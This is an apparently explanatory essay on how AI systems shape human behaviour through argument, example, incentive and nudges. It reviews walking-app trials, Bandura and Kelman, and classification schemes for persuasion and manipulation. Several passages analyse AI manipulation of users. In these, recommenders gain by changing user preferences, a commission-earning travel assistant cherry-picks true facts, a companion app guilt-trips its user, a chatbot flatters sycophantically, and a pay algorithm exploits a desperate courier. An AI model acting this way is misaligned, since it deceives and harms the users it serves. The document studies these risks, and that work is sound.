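# Influence by AI systems on human behaviour through argument, example and incentive

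## What it means for an AI system to influence behaviour

An AI system influences behaviour when something it does changes what a person believes, wants or does. A chatbot that talks a customer out of a purchase has influenced them, and so has a video site whose next suggestion keeps a viewer up past midnight. The effect may be good or bad for the person.

A company that builds an app to get its users walking every day can try to influence them in several ways. The app can explain that regular activity lowers the risk of diabetes and heart disease. This is influence by argument, which gives the user reasons or information, true or false. The app can also influence by example, presenting a character, such as a cartoon neighbour who walks every morning and chats about it afterwards, in the hope that users copy her. It can offer an incentive, a benefit or cost attached to a choice, such as points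 or cash for steps. Or it can nudge users by holding its reminder until a dry half-hour after lunch. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that shifts choices without removing any options or significantly changing the incentives. Researchers have published much finer classifications, but these four cover the basic psychology.

An AI system can influence people without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately do not require intent. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 talked at length with LaMDA, the company's conversational model, and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted.

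### How each route works

Reasons influence behaviour by changing beliefs. A user who thinks walking does nothing for her blood pressure may go for a walk once she learns otherwise, provided she reads the message, believes it and cares about her blood pressure. This effect is hard to isolate. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported on a smartphone study that compared instructions to read heart-health guidelines with hourly reminders to stand, prompts to reach 10,000 steps, and coaching based on the person's own activity. Average daily steps rose by at least 226 under each of them. But an instruction to read health advice also reminds people that somebody is counting their steps, so the reasons may not account for the whole increase.

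An example can influence behaviour without offering a reason or a reward. In the classic demonstration, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 72 nursery-school children at Stanford. A third of the children made pictures at a table while an adult across the room sat on an inflated doll, punched its nose, hit it with a mallet and kicked it about. Another third saw an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the rest saw no adult model. Nobody told the children to watch. The experimenter then mildly frustrated each child by taking away some attractive toys, and let the child play for 20 minutes in a different room without the adult model. All but two of the children who had seen the attack reproduced its distinctive acts, while about 70% of the children in the other groups scored zero for imitation. The main scorer was one of the adult models and could usually tell which children had watched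 an attack, but a second observer independently scored half the sessions and agreed closely. The study shows that children copy without reward, but it does not show how long the effect lasts, because the test came straight after the demonstration.

People can learn a behaviour without performing it. According to TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)*, a summary from the University of Geneva, observers must attend to a behaviour, remember it, be physically able to reproduce it and have a motive to do so before they copy it. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes a 1965 experiment in which Bandura separated motive from the other requirements. Children who saw an adult punished copied less than the others, but the difference disappeared once the experimenters offered stickers and juice for every act a child could reproduce. The children who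 copied less had therefore learned the acts but held back. In the walking app, a character who walks daily likewise teaches users what people do and what comes of it. A character who comes home soaked and grumbling might teach the same routine but discourage users from following it.

Payment can change what people do without changing what they believe. A user who thinks walking is pointless may still do it for two dollars. In *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues (2019) ran a trial with 3,515 users of a platform that already paid ten cents per 10,000 steps. For two weeks they raised the rate twentyfold, to an average of two dollars, for three quarters of the users. Those users took 135 more steps a day than the ones on the old rate (95% confidence interval 41 to 229), an increase of roughly 2% on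 a base of about 6,800. The effect depended a good deal on the payment schedule. A flat rate added 307 steps a day, while a rate that started low and climbed added practically none, although both offered the same total.

A timed reminder mostly works by drawing attention to an action when it is easy to do. HeartSteps, a research app for encouraging physical activity, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports a six-week trial with 44 adults in which software decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's situation. A suggestion added an average of 35 steps, or 14%, over the next 30 minutes. The p-value was .06, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The suggestions had content as well as timing, so they were not pure nudges.

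### Why some effects outlast the influence

An AI system's influence may or may not last after a company stops paying or a user deletes the app. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman offered an account of what happens in such cases. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), he distinguished three processes by which people accept influence, and he restated the model in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

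Compliance means going along with another party's influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The behaviour tends to appear only while the other party can observe it. Identification means going along to keep up a relationship that is part of how the person sees themselves, either by meeting the other party's expectations or by trying to be like them. That behaviour continues without an observer, but only while the relationship is on the person's mind. Internalisation means accepting the behaviour because it fits one's own values. It then tends to appear whenever those values are relevant, whoever first suggested it.

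Kelman tested this on Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation decision. The recordings presented the speaker as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. Students then filled in three questionnaires: one where the speaker could see their answers, one where the speaker was merely fresh in their minds, and one with neither condition. As Kelman had predicted, the powerful speaker's effect depended on the speaker seeing the answers, the attractive speaker's on being fresh in students' minds, and the credible speaker's on neither. However, the study measured attitudes reported on questionnaires, and a behaviour such as taking a daily walk requires more than an attitude.

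Paying for steps looks like compliance, the cartoon neighbour encourages identification, and good reasons from a credible source can lead to internalisation. These matches are loose, because a user may walk to win the character's approval, which is compliance, and may never internalise sound advice from an app she distrusts. A phone that counts steps also keeps the user under permanent observation, so compliance could last as long as the counting and payments continue.

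The payment trials partly support Kelman. Bachireddy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in the three weeks after the extra pay ended. Users on the flat rate kept walking about 330 more steps a day for a week, but by the third week they were level with the control group. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* reports a trial with overweight veterans in which a game with money at stake raised step counts, but at follow-up the gap had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 564 steps a day. However, *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review, includes a scheme that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. After the payments stopped, the share of people using the gym stayed 3.6 percentage points above the control group among people who had not been members before, and 9.3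 points above among existing members. Perhaps some of them had formed a habit or found that they liked going. Another possibility, from Bandura's (2001) *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, is that media can link people to social networks and communities, which then encourage them. A user who joins a walking group could get that encouragement from its members and no longer need the app.

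### The systems concerned

Recommenders choose or rank what a person sees, such as the next video or product. According to Burtell and Woodside, their operators often optimise them for time spent on the service or for conversion rate, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up. Chatbots hold conversations, so they can argue and answer objections. Companion apps are chatbots built for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, so Kelman's identification is the process most relevant to them. One user of Replika, a popular companion app, described the bot to researchers as a "wife kind of thing". The developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. An in-house study reported 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between humans.

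Robots have bodies, so they can demonstrate an exercise or be in the room while somebody decides whether to do it. Pay-setting algorithms, which calculate what a driver or courier gets for the next job, influence behaviour almost entirely through incentive. Most other products combine argument, example and incentive, as the walking app does.

### Reward signals and incentives

Many of these systems improve through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms. An agent, the running algorithm, observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is usually to find a policy that collects as much reward as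 possible over time. In the settings the paper reviews, which include health apps, tutoring systems and online marketplaces, the environment consists largely of people.

The second version of HeartSteps, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), uses an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. The information it uses includes the user's location, the temperature and recent step counts. Its reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each night the algorithm updates its estimates of when this user responds. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* explains that if she tends to walk after morning suggestions and ignores those that arrive at work, the chance of a suggestion goes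 up in the morning and down at work.

A rule that chased only the next half-hour would probably pester people. Liao and colleagues therefore track a "dosage" of recent prompts:

X(t+1) = 0.95 × X(t) + 1 if the app has sent any prompt since the last decision, and 0.95 × X(t) if it has not.

With five decisions a day, the weight of one prompt halves in a little under three days. The algorithm sends a suggestion when its estimate of the immediate gain exceeds an estimated future loss that depends on the dosage. It draws the estimate of the gain at random from the range that is plausible given the data so far, a technique called Thompson sampling. When there is little data, it therefore sends a suggestion on some occasions and not on others, and it learns from the results of both.

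The reward signal is a number inside the software that the user never receives, whereas an incentive goes to the person. HeartSteps can use a reward signal without paying her. The two can also conflict. A company could pay users for walking while training the algorithm to maximise minutes spent in the app. The user would then have a reason to go out, but training would push the software towards keeping her at home using the app.

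### What counts as wellbeing

Even a reward signal based on steps does not measure whether the user's life goes better, which people understand in several ways.

- **Felt experience:** how pleasant or unpleasant her moments are. A walk she hates counts against, however healthy it is.
- **Life satisfaction:** her own verdict on her life as a whole. She might dislike most of the walks and still be pleased with the year.
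- **Fulfilled considered preferences:** whether she gets what she would want after informed reflection, which may differ from what she reaches for at ten at night.
- **Objective goods:** things such as health, knowledge and friendship that are supposed to make a life better whether or not she enjoys or asks for them.

These views of what is good for a person differ most over companion apps. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot loves her may feel wonderful. On the felt-experience view, that is a gain. A defender of objective goods would say she still lacks a friend. On the considered-preferences view, whether she is better off depends on what she would want if she knew the truth.

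Researchers can measure some of this influence by asking people about their feelings and attitudes. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* describes a six-week walking programme that assessed how people felt and thought about walking separately from their step counts. The programme also varied whether its suggestions came with pictures of cute animals.

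Clicks and time spent measure none of the four directly. A click records which of the options on the screen somebody chose at one moment. It is some evidence of what the person prefers, as economists often assume of choices, but it does not show whether they would endorse the choice on reflection. Time spent is weaker evidence, because Xiaoice's 23 turns could come from good company, from loneliness, or from a bot that ends every message with a question. People may also open a walking app less once it has worked.

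### What different studies can establish

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which condition. The groups then resemble each other on average, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. They learn the average effect on one outcome, over one period, against one alternative. The payment trial of Bachireddy and colleagues covered two weeks of extra pay for people already signed up to a rewards platform, and it could not count steps taken without a pedometer. Users on the higher rates recorded steps on about 79% of days and the control group on 76%, so some of the apparent increase in walking might have been better record-keeping. To account for this, the researchers filled in the missing days with each person's earlier average.

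HeartSteps randomised moments instead of people, a design called a micro-randomised trial. This design works well for measuring a prompt's effect over the next half-hour, but is much less useful for finding out whether the person is fitter months later. *Did we personalize? (2023)*, which analyses a later HeartSteps trial with 91 users, also uses the 30-minute step count as the algorithm's reward.

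Observational studies record what people do with systems that companies have already released. They can cover far more users than a trial, over a much longer period, and can turn up rare harms that a trial of a few hundred people would miss. Their weakness is that users choose what to use and how much. People who switch on walking reminders probably meant to walk more anyway, and people who spend hours with a companion app may have been lonely before they installed it. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, follow the same people over time, or look for an abrupt change such as the removal of a feature. These methods help, but they all leave more room for doubt than random assignment does.

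Conceptual arguments address questions that counting a user's steps can't settle, such as whether a reminder timed for a moment of weakness is manipulation, or whether paying a very poor user to walk is coercive. They can also show that a mechanism is possible, sometimes with a simulation. Burtell and Woodside cite a Berkeley group that simulated people using a recommender and found that their preferences could shift away from where they would have gone naturally. Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether real recommenders change preferences to make users easier to predict.

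## How researchers classify AI influence

Some researchers classify AI influence by what happens to the person's options, some by the role the system plays, and others by whether it manipulates anyone. Most published classifications do not divide it into argument, example and incentive. Researchers designed them for different purposes, from planning health programmes to writing rules for chatbots, so a category that helps with one may not help with another. The walking app is a convenient test case because it uses argument (health advice), example (the cartoon neighbour) and incentive (cash for steps).

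### Sorting by what happens to the choice

One scheme classifies influence by how the system acts on a person's choice. A system coerces if it removes options or attaches conditions to them. A site that won't play a video until the viewer has watched an advert is mildly coercive in this sense. A system deceives if it misrepresents an option. Clickbait is deceptive because the headline gives the reader a false idea of what she will get, even though she has a sensible reason to click. All other influence counts as persuasion, so this category covers much more than giving reasons.

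The scheme distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. In trading, the system offers something that should benefit both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click or a discount in return for a sale. In nudging, it relies on a predictable mental habit, such as picking the first item in a list. A nudge can leave the user better or worse off.

This classification works well for recommenders, which mostly select and arrange options, but it distinguishes oddly between payment in attention and payment in money. It counts a site as coercing a viewer if it makes her watch a thirty-second advert before a video, but as trading with her if it charges fifty cents, even though she might much prefer the advert. The walking app's health advice doesn't fit neatly either, because a true statement about blood pressure exploits no bias and it would be strange to call it a trade.

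Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, start from power, which they define as one actor's ability to get another to do something the other would not otherwise do. They ask what kind of intervention achieves this and describe four:

- Restrictions make an action impossible or very difficult.
- Incentives make an action more or less appealing, through money, legal punishment or shame.
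- Instructions tell a person what to do, as when Uber's app sends a driver to a particular passenger.
- Persuasion works through a message that leads the person to act voluntarily.

Some researchers call AI a "general-purpose power technology" because it can help with all four kinds of intervention. Each requires someone to collect information about a person, interpret it and choose a response. Older software could interpret simple measurements, such as the speed of a car. Newer systems can also judge qualities such as an employee's politeness to clients, which would let an employer pay a bonus for it.

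Instructions are the weak point of this scheme. Shevlane and Dafoe assume that the person will comply, and say that authority or incentives may be the reason. Uber can automatically suspend drivers who accept too few trips, so a driver may follow the app's instruction for fear of suspension. Classifying this as an instruction leaves out the incentive that makes her obey. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and add recommender systems, nudges and selective disclosure as further interventions. They keep recommenders separate from persuasion because a recommender does not produce the content it shows.

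The Behaviour Change Wheel, a framework that Michie and colleagues published in 2011, lists persuasion, modelling (giving people an example to copy) and incentivisation as separate functions, so it covers all three parts of the walking app. But the framework is for people planning interventions, and it fits poorly with effects that nobody planned, such as Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient.

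### Sorting by the system's role

Another scheme covers only influence that leads people to act unethically, and asks what part the system plays. It has four roles:

- A role model behaves badly where people can see and copy it. Human traders, for instance, might imitate the manipulative strategies of a trading algorithm.
- An adviser recommends the bad act.
- A partner takes part in it, as when a student and a text generator produce a fake essay together.
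- A delegate acts for a person who has only set a goal. A shop owner who tells pricing software to maximise profit could end up fixing prices with a competitor's software without knowing it.

AI systems that act as role models or advisers can change a person's view of what is acceptable. Those that act as partners or delegates mainly make it easier to do wrong without feeling bad about it. Delegation is a useful addition to argument, example and incentive because those three categories don't cover it. For example, pricing software that colludes on a shop owner's behalf makes her part of a scheme she might have refused to join in person, even though it gives her no reasons, shows her no conduct to copy and needn't reward her for choosing collusion.

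Incentives don't obviously fit any of these roles. Suppose a delivery platform's software pays a bonus for trips that a courier can finish in time only by speeding. The software isn't speeding, hasn't recommended speeding and isn't carrying out a task for the courier. Calling it a partner because both sides profit would stretch the word.

### Separating manipulation from other influence

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, ask by what means an assistant affects a user's beliefs or behaviour. They distinguish five modes of influence:

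- Rational persuasion appeals to a person's capacity to reason, for example by explaining what exercise does for the heart.
- Manipulation typically bypasses that capacity. A fitness assistant might play on a user's worries about her body to keep her exercising.
- Deception aims to make a person believe something false.
- Coercion makes a person do something against her choice, or because she has no acceptable alternative. The standard case is a threat of serious violence.
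- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. An online casino does this if its software detects that a gambling addict is about to leave and offers her a free bet.

The modes can overlap. Gabriel and colleagues leave open whether deception is a kind of manipulation or the other way round.

They also say that their definitions are non-moralised. On a moralised definition of manipulation, the fact that an act is manipulative always counts morally against it. A non-moralised definition describes only how the act works, so whether the act is wrong is a separate question. Suppose an app plays on a user's vanity to get her to take her heart medicine. Someone using a non-moralised definition can call this manipulation without conceding that anything counts morally against it.

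Exploitation does not fit this approach very well, because its definition contains the word "unfair". Nobody can tell whether the casino exploits its customers without first deciding what would be fair to them. A larger gap is that none of the five modes describes an ordinary incentive, such as paying a comfortably-off user two dollars to walk. The payment gives her no reason to think walking is good for her, does not deceive her, leaves her free to refuse and takes no obvious advantage of her.

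In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use a simpler division than the influence chapter in Gabriel and colleagues' report, of which El-Sayed was also first author. They set aside exploitation and physical coercion and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user does, believes or prefers. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the user's autonomy or the quality of their decision. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

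El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way the system influences someone, and outcome harm comes from the result. In their view, rational persuasion involves no process harm as long as the user can understand it, while manipulation does involve process harm because it interferes with her ability to decide for herself. Either can cause outcome harm. For example, a user might develop an eating disorder after a chatbot gives her good reasons to eat more healthily.

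The researchers also list features that help a model persuade, for developers to use, and rank groups of these features by risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest, followed by human-like features, trust-building and changes to the choice environment. Personalisation ranks lowest. The researchers say the ordering "is not an exact science".

Messages that mix different kinds of influence are hard to classify, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their main distinction is difficult to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about his body. The shame may be why the client pays attention to the evidence, so labelling each sentence separately could misdescribe how the coach influences him.

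*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ, rather than sorting influence into categories. It focuses on systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it.

Here, **incentive** refers to the system's own reward signal. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score during training. A recommender trained to collect clicks over a long period may have one, because changing what a user likes can make her more likely to click later.

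A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers.

**Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.

**Harm.** This concerns whether the influence leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been.

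Each axis causes problems as part of a definition. A system with random settings could, by extraordinary luck, manipulate someone even though no training encouraged it, and a system whose training rewarded manipulation might never learn to manipulate. A definition without intent would include a system that produced one manipulative message by chance while exploring, but researchers disagree about how to measure intent. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) takes a middle position by looking for influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. YouTube's recommender optimizes for engagement, so its influence on viewers is not accidental, even if no engineer intended to keep a particular person watching all night.

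Defining manipulation as covert influence raises a different difficulty. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while a person who knows and doesn't assent is being coerced. A companion app might claim to be lonely whenever its user tries to log off. She knows what it is doing, resents it and stays anyway. By this test the app coerces her. Yet she could close it at any moment, and Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving a person with only one acceptable choice. "Manipulation" seems the better word, even though the influence isn't covert.

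### Where argument, example and incentive fit

The table shows where each route fits in each scheme. If a scheme does not mention a route, the entry gives the nearest category or indicates that there is none.

| Scheme | Argument | Example | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the choice | Persuasion, though neither trading nor nudging fits well; deception if it misleads | No category of its own | Trading, a kind of persuasion |
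| Shevlane and Dafoe | Persuasion | None | Incentives, separate from persuasion |
| Behaviour Change Wheel | Persuasion | Modelling | Incentivisation |
| Role of the system | Adviser | Role model | None; partner is the nearest |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Rational persuasion; otherwise manipulation or deception | None | Coercion if irresistible, exploitation if unfair, otherwise none |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Rational persuasion or manipulation | None; social conformity pressure is the nearest | Coercion if irresistible; false promises of reward are manipulation |
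| Carroll and colleagues | Persuasion if the person is aware and assents | No category of its own | No category of its own; "incentives" means the system's training reward |

Only the Behaviour Change Wheel and the role-based scheme clearly include influence by example. El-Sayed and colleagues come close with social conformity pressure, which includes a chatbot telling a user what most other people do. But hearing about other people's behaviour is different from watching it. The children in Bandura's doll experiment copied an adult without anyone telling them what was normal. This gap could matter because a developer who checks a chatbot's messages for threats and false claims may overlook what users learn from a character who is rude to waiters or cheats at games.

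The disagreement over incentives is partly about words. Two researchers could agree on everything that happened when the walking app paid a user two dollars and still disagree about whether it persuaded her. Under the scheme based on choices, it did, because it traded with her without coercing or deceiving her. Shevlane and Dafoe would call the payment an incentive, which they list separately from persuasion.

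Gabriel and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues both explain that coercion can work through "irresistible incentives". Gabriel and colleagues admit that this term is vague, since many offers and threats fall between the clearly resistible and the clearly irresistible. Most people could easily turn down an offer of two dollars, but someone with nothing to eat that day might find it hard to refuse.

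### Three borderline cases

#### A true but selective argument

Suppose a travel assistant earns commission on train tickets. A user asks for the best way to get to another city, and the assistant tells her about two real, recent plane crashes.

Carroll and colleagues show that manipulation can consist of true statements, using the example of someone who mentions real crashes to keep another person off a plane. El-Sayed and colleagues group cherry-picking with default settings as ways of altering the choice environment, and rank this group as less risky than deception. Shevlane and Dafoe list selective disclosure separately from persuasion. In the scheme based on choices, a message to a user about plane crashes is a nudge if it only brings crashes to mind, and deception if it gives the user a false idea of the danger.

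Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant's openness about its goals and capabilities supports rational persuasion only as far as it is full and non-selective. Applied to facts in general, that standard would disqualify all advice, because every argument leaves something out. It seems more useful to ask whether the missing information would have changed the user's mind. The travel assistant left out how rarely planes crash and how it earns its commission, and either fact might well have changed her mind. An app that recommends walking without mentioning the price of shoes has probably left out nothing that matters.

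#### An offer to a desperate person

Gabriel and colleagues describe a traveller dying of thirst in the desert who meets someone who has plenty of water but charges a high price for it. The traveller is better off buying the water, but Gabriel and colleagues still call the sale exploitation because the seller takes unfair advantage of the traveller's situation.

Suppose a pay-setting algorithm learns that a courier accepts lower fees in the last week of the month, and offers her $4 for a trip that would earn other couriers $7. She takes it because her rent is due. This is trading in the scheme based on choices, since both sides gain. Shevlane and Dafoe would simply call it an incentive. Gabriel and colleagues could call it exploitation, and perhaps also coercion, since their account of coercion covers acts a person performs because she has no acceptable alternative.

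One way to tell an offer from coercion is to ask who made the alternatives so bad. A robber forces the victim to choose between money and life, and the victim would be better off without the robber. The courier was already short of money before the algorithm made its offer, and without the offer she would have $4 less. This explains why the offer feels less like coercion, though it doesn't make the fee fair. The influence may also be partly covert, because the courier can see the fee but perhaps not that the software has calculated how little she will accept.

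#### Praise from a chatbot

When a chatbot tells a user that her poem is superb, and she takes this as an assessment, it is influence by argument because it gives her evidence that the poem is good. If the chatbot praises her only on days when she has written something, the praise is also an incentive to write. If it praises her whatever she does, the praise cannot reward writing in particular, but it may reward her for opening the app.

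Praise from a chatbot can make a user like the chatbot and accept its later advice more readily, so El-Sayed and colleagues put praise and flattery under trust and rapport. Gabriel and colleagues list flattery as a form of emotional pressure, along with guilt-tripping and blackmail. Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss praise, but they count shame as an incentive, which suggests that praise would be one too.

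El-Sayed and colleagues define flattery between humans as insincere praise. This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no sincere opinion to depart from. When a chatbot praises a user's poem, a more practical test is whether it would have praised a bad poem just as warmly. If so, the user learns nothing about her poem from the praise, and she could waste a year sending it to publishers. If not, the praise is ordinary feedback, even if she enjoys it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

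### Why the mechanism does not settle the harm

Researchers cannot tell from how an influence works whether it leaves anyone worse off. Sound reasons can lead to bad results when the person lacks an important fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to serve a child a nutritious meal who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The same message can also help one person and harm another. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger a user who is already underweight.

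Influence that bypasses reasoning can do good. Gabriel and colleagues describe German motorways where painted lines get closer together as drivers approach a dangerous stretch. Drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. Carroll and colleagues mention organ-donor forms, where changing the default can greatly increase registrations because people tend to keep it. Some would call this beneficial manipulation.

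Others would reply that any influence of this kind harms people by interfering with their autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues broadly agree, and so count process harm separately, but they also accept that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. On this view, knowing the mechanism is enough to identify a harm, but not to decide whether a driver who brakes in time has lost more than she has gained.

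Any claim about outcome harm needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean random posts, posts in reverse date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. A user might be better off with the recommender than with random posts, but worse off than if she had never joined the platform.

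Gabriel and colleagues also judge particular cases by the influencer's intent, the balance of power, who gains and who loses, and what people expect from the relationship. Most people think advertising is acceptable in a market, but the same sales pitch could be much more troubling from a companion app that the user regards as a friend.

Although much depends on the case, Cardiff University's post argues for using categories rather than simply describing the harm, because there are too many instances of influence to evaluate one by one. A regulator who knows that a recommender and a misleading email are both manipulative can cover both with one rule. El-Sayed and colleagues add that process harms are easier to work on than outcome harms, because many other causes affect what eventually happens to a user. A developer can test a chatbot for fearmongering before releasing it, but the same test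 would pass the advice to count calories, whichever of the two users received it.

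## When a system gains from acting against the user's interest

A recommender trained to collect clicks or purchases scores well only if people click or buy, whether or not that is good for them. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) set out a simple model of this arrangement in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, and use it as the basis for dividing influence into coercion, deception, trading and nudging.

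### A model of the system and its user

The model describes a repeated exchange. On a video site, the system chooses what to show, in what order, with which pictures and when. The user then clicks on something or leaves. Her choice determines the system's score and provides some information about her knowledge and preferences. The system uses this to adjust its predictions before choosing again.

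Each time, the system compares the expected utility of its possible actions:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is an action, such as showing a particular video, and sᵢ is the current state of the system's environment, which includes the user. Each sⱼ is a state that could follow, such as the user clicking or leaving. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability of that state if the system takes action a in state sᵢ, and U(a, sⱼ) is the value of the result to the system. For each action, the system multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

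If a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0, an advert's expected score is the probability of a click. Google's advertising system also factors in price. Suppose one advert has a 2% chance of a click that pays $3, and another a 5% chance of one that pays $1. The first is worth six cents on average and the second five, so the first wins even though fewer people would click on it.

The user's own utility function doesn't appear in the formula, though the system may still estimate what she values because that helps to predict her clicks. The system and the user are in effect cooperating if her function and the system's favour the same options, but if the functions favour different options, the system can sometimes do better by steering her towards one that is worse for her.

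Few real systems calculate all this. Burr and colleagues point out that most learn rules of thumb from experience, and that a designer's experiments or the software's own learning can produce a very effective one by accident. A site could therefore exploit a weakness in its users that nobody at the company has noticed.

A system can't tell from clicks alone whether a user needs something or finds it hard to resist. Burr and colleagues cite data from Moment, an app that tracks phone use, in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64% regretted their use of it. People who install a tracker are probably more worried about their habits than most, but a system that scored time spent would have counted all 59 minutes as a success.

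### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a video site can show a user one of two items. Item A has an exaggerated headline, so she loses a little whenever she clicks on it. Item B attracts fewer clicks but is worth watching. If she doesn't click, she neither gains nor loses.

| Item | Probability of a click | Value to the user when clicked | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
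| B | 0.20 | +2 | +0.40 |

A system that maximises clicks shows A. A system that maximises value to the user shows B. Suppose the company wants some of each and trains the system to maximise w × clicks + (1 − w) × user value, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The expected scores are:

A: 0.30w − 0.30(1 − w) = 0.60w − 0.30

B: 0.20w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 − 0.20w

Showing A instead of B gives the company 0.10 more clicks and the user 0.70 fewer units of value. A therefore scores higher only when a click counts for more than seven times as much as a unit of user value, which means w must exceed 0.875.

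The threshold depends on how the company's formula scales user value. On the scale used here, the company could care mainly about clicks and still show B. If the formula instead counted each unit of user value as only a tenth of a unit, the system would pick A whenever w exceeded about 0.41.

Measurement is a worse problem, because the company can't observe value to the user and has to use a proxy, such as a rating. Suppose users rate A just after clicking, before they are disappointed, and their ratings put its value at +1 instead of −1. A then scores 0.30 whatever the weight, and it beats B whenever w exceeds 0.5. With w at 0.6, the company would think it was giving its users' interests substantial weight, but the system would keep showing them the item that makes them worse off.

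### How the user changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. Burr and colleagues use the term "second-order effects" for lasting changes in a person's beliefs or desires that result from long interaction with a system. A system may cause such changes even if it is rewarded only for the user's next click.

Their example of a change in belief begins with a user whose political views lead her to read certain articles. The system recommends similar ones. She treats what she sees as a fair sample of opinion, although the system selected it to get clicks, and her views become a little more extreme. She then clicks on more extreme articles, and the system adjusts again. Wants can change in much the same way. A user who occasionally finds something delightful on a site may come back more often to look for it, which gives the system more data on what delights her.

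Both are positive feedback loops, in which each change increases the next. Many interactions have no such loop. For example, a user who comes to book a holiday leaves once she has booked it.

Burr and colleagues offer these loops mainly as possibilities to investigate. On beliefs, they cite a study by a research team working with Facebook, which found that the site's ranking slightly reduced users' exposure to opposing political views and that the make-up of users' own networks reduced it more. They say there is not enough evidence to settle the question of addiction to apps.

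### Why optimising over many steps matters

In the politics example, the system changes the user by accident. Carroll and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain how a system could score higher by changing the user. Decision nodes mark where the system acts, structure nodes represent facts about the environment, such as the user's current tastes, and utility nodes represent whatever training maximises.

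In their diagram of a recommender, the system sees the user's state s₁, shows her a post a₁ and receives a reward r₁. The post also affects her next state, s₂, which helps to determine the next reward, r₂. So there is a path from the system's action to a later reward that runs through the user:

a₁ → s₂ → r₂

When a path of this kind leads to something the system is trained to maximise, researchers say the system has an instrumental control incentive on whatever lies along the path, here the user's state. If training counts only r₁, the system has no such incentive, because the path does not lead to r₁. If training counts the sum of all the rewards, the system can score higher by moving the user into a state where later rewards are easier to get.

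Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the site chooses between item A, which the user clicks on with probability 0.30 every day, and item C, a long drama series. She clicks on an episode of the series with probability 0.10 on each of the first five days. After that she is hooked, and the probability rises to 0.50. A system that maximises the next click never shows her C, because she is more likely to click on A at first. Over 30 days, however, A brings in 9 expected clicks and C brings in 13, with C pulling ahead after the tenth day. A system that maximises clicks over a month would therefore show her C despite the low click rate at the start.

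The diagram shows that the system can gain by changing the user, but not whether the change is good for her. She might be delighted with her series. A language course could have the same numbers if its early lessons were slow and she came to want more, and few people would object to a system that got her through the first week. Carroll and colleagues describe a less welcome version with the same diagram, in which the site nudges people into a long series and they continue because they have already spent so many hours on it.

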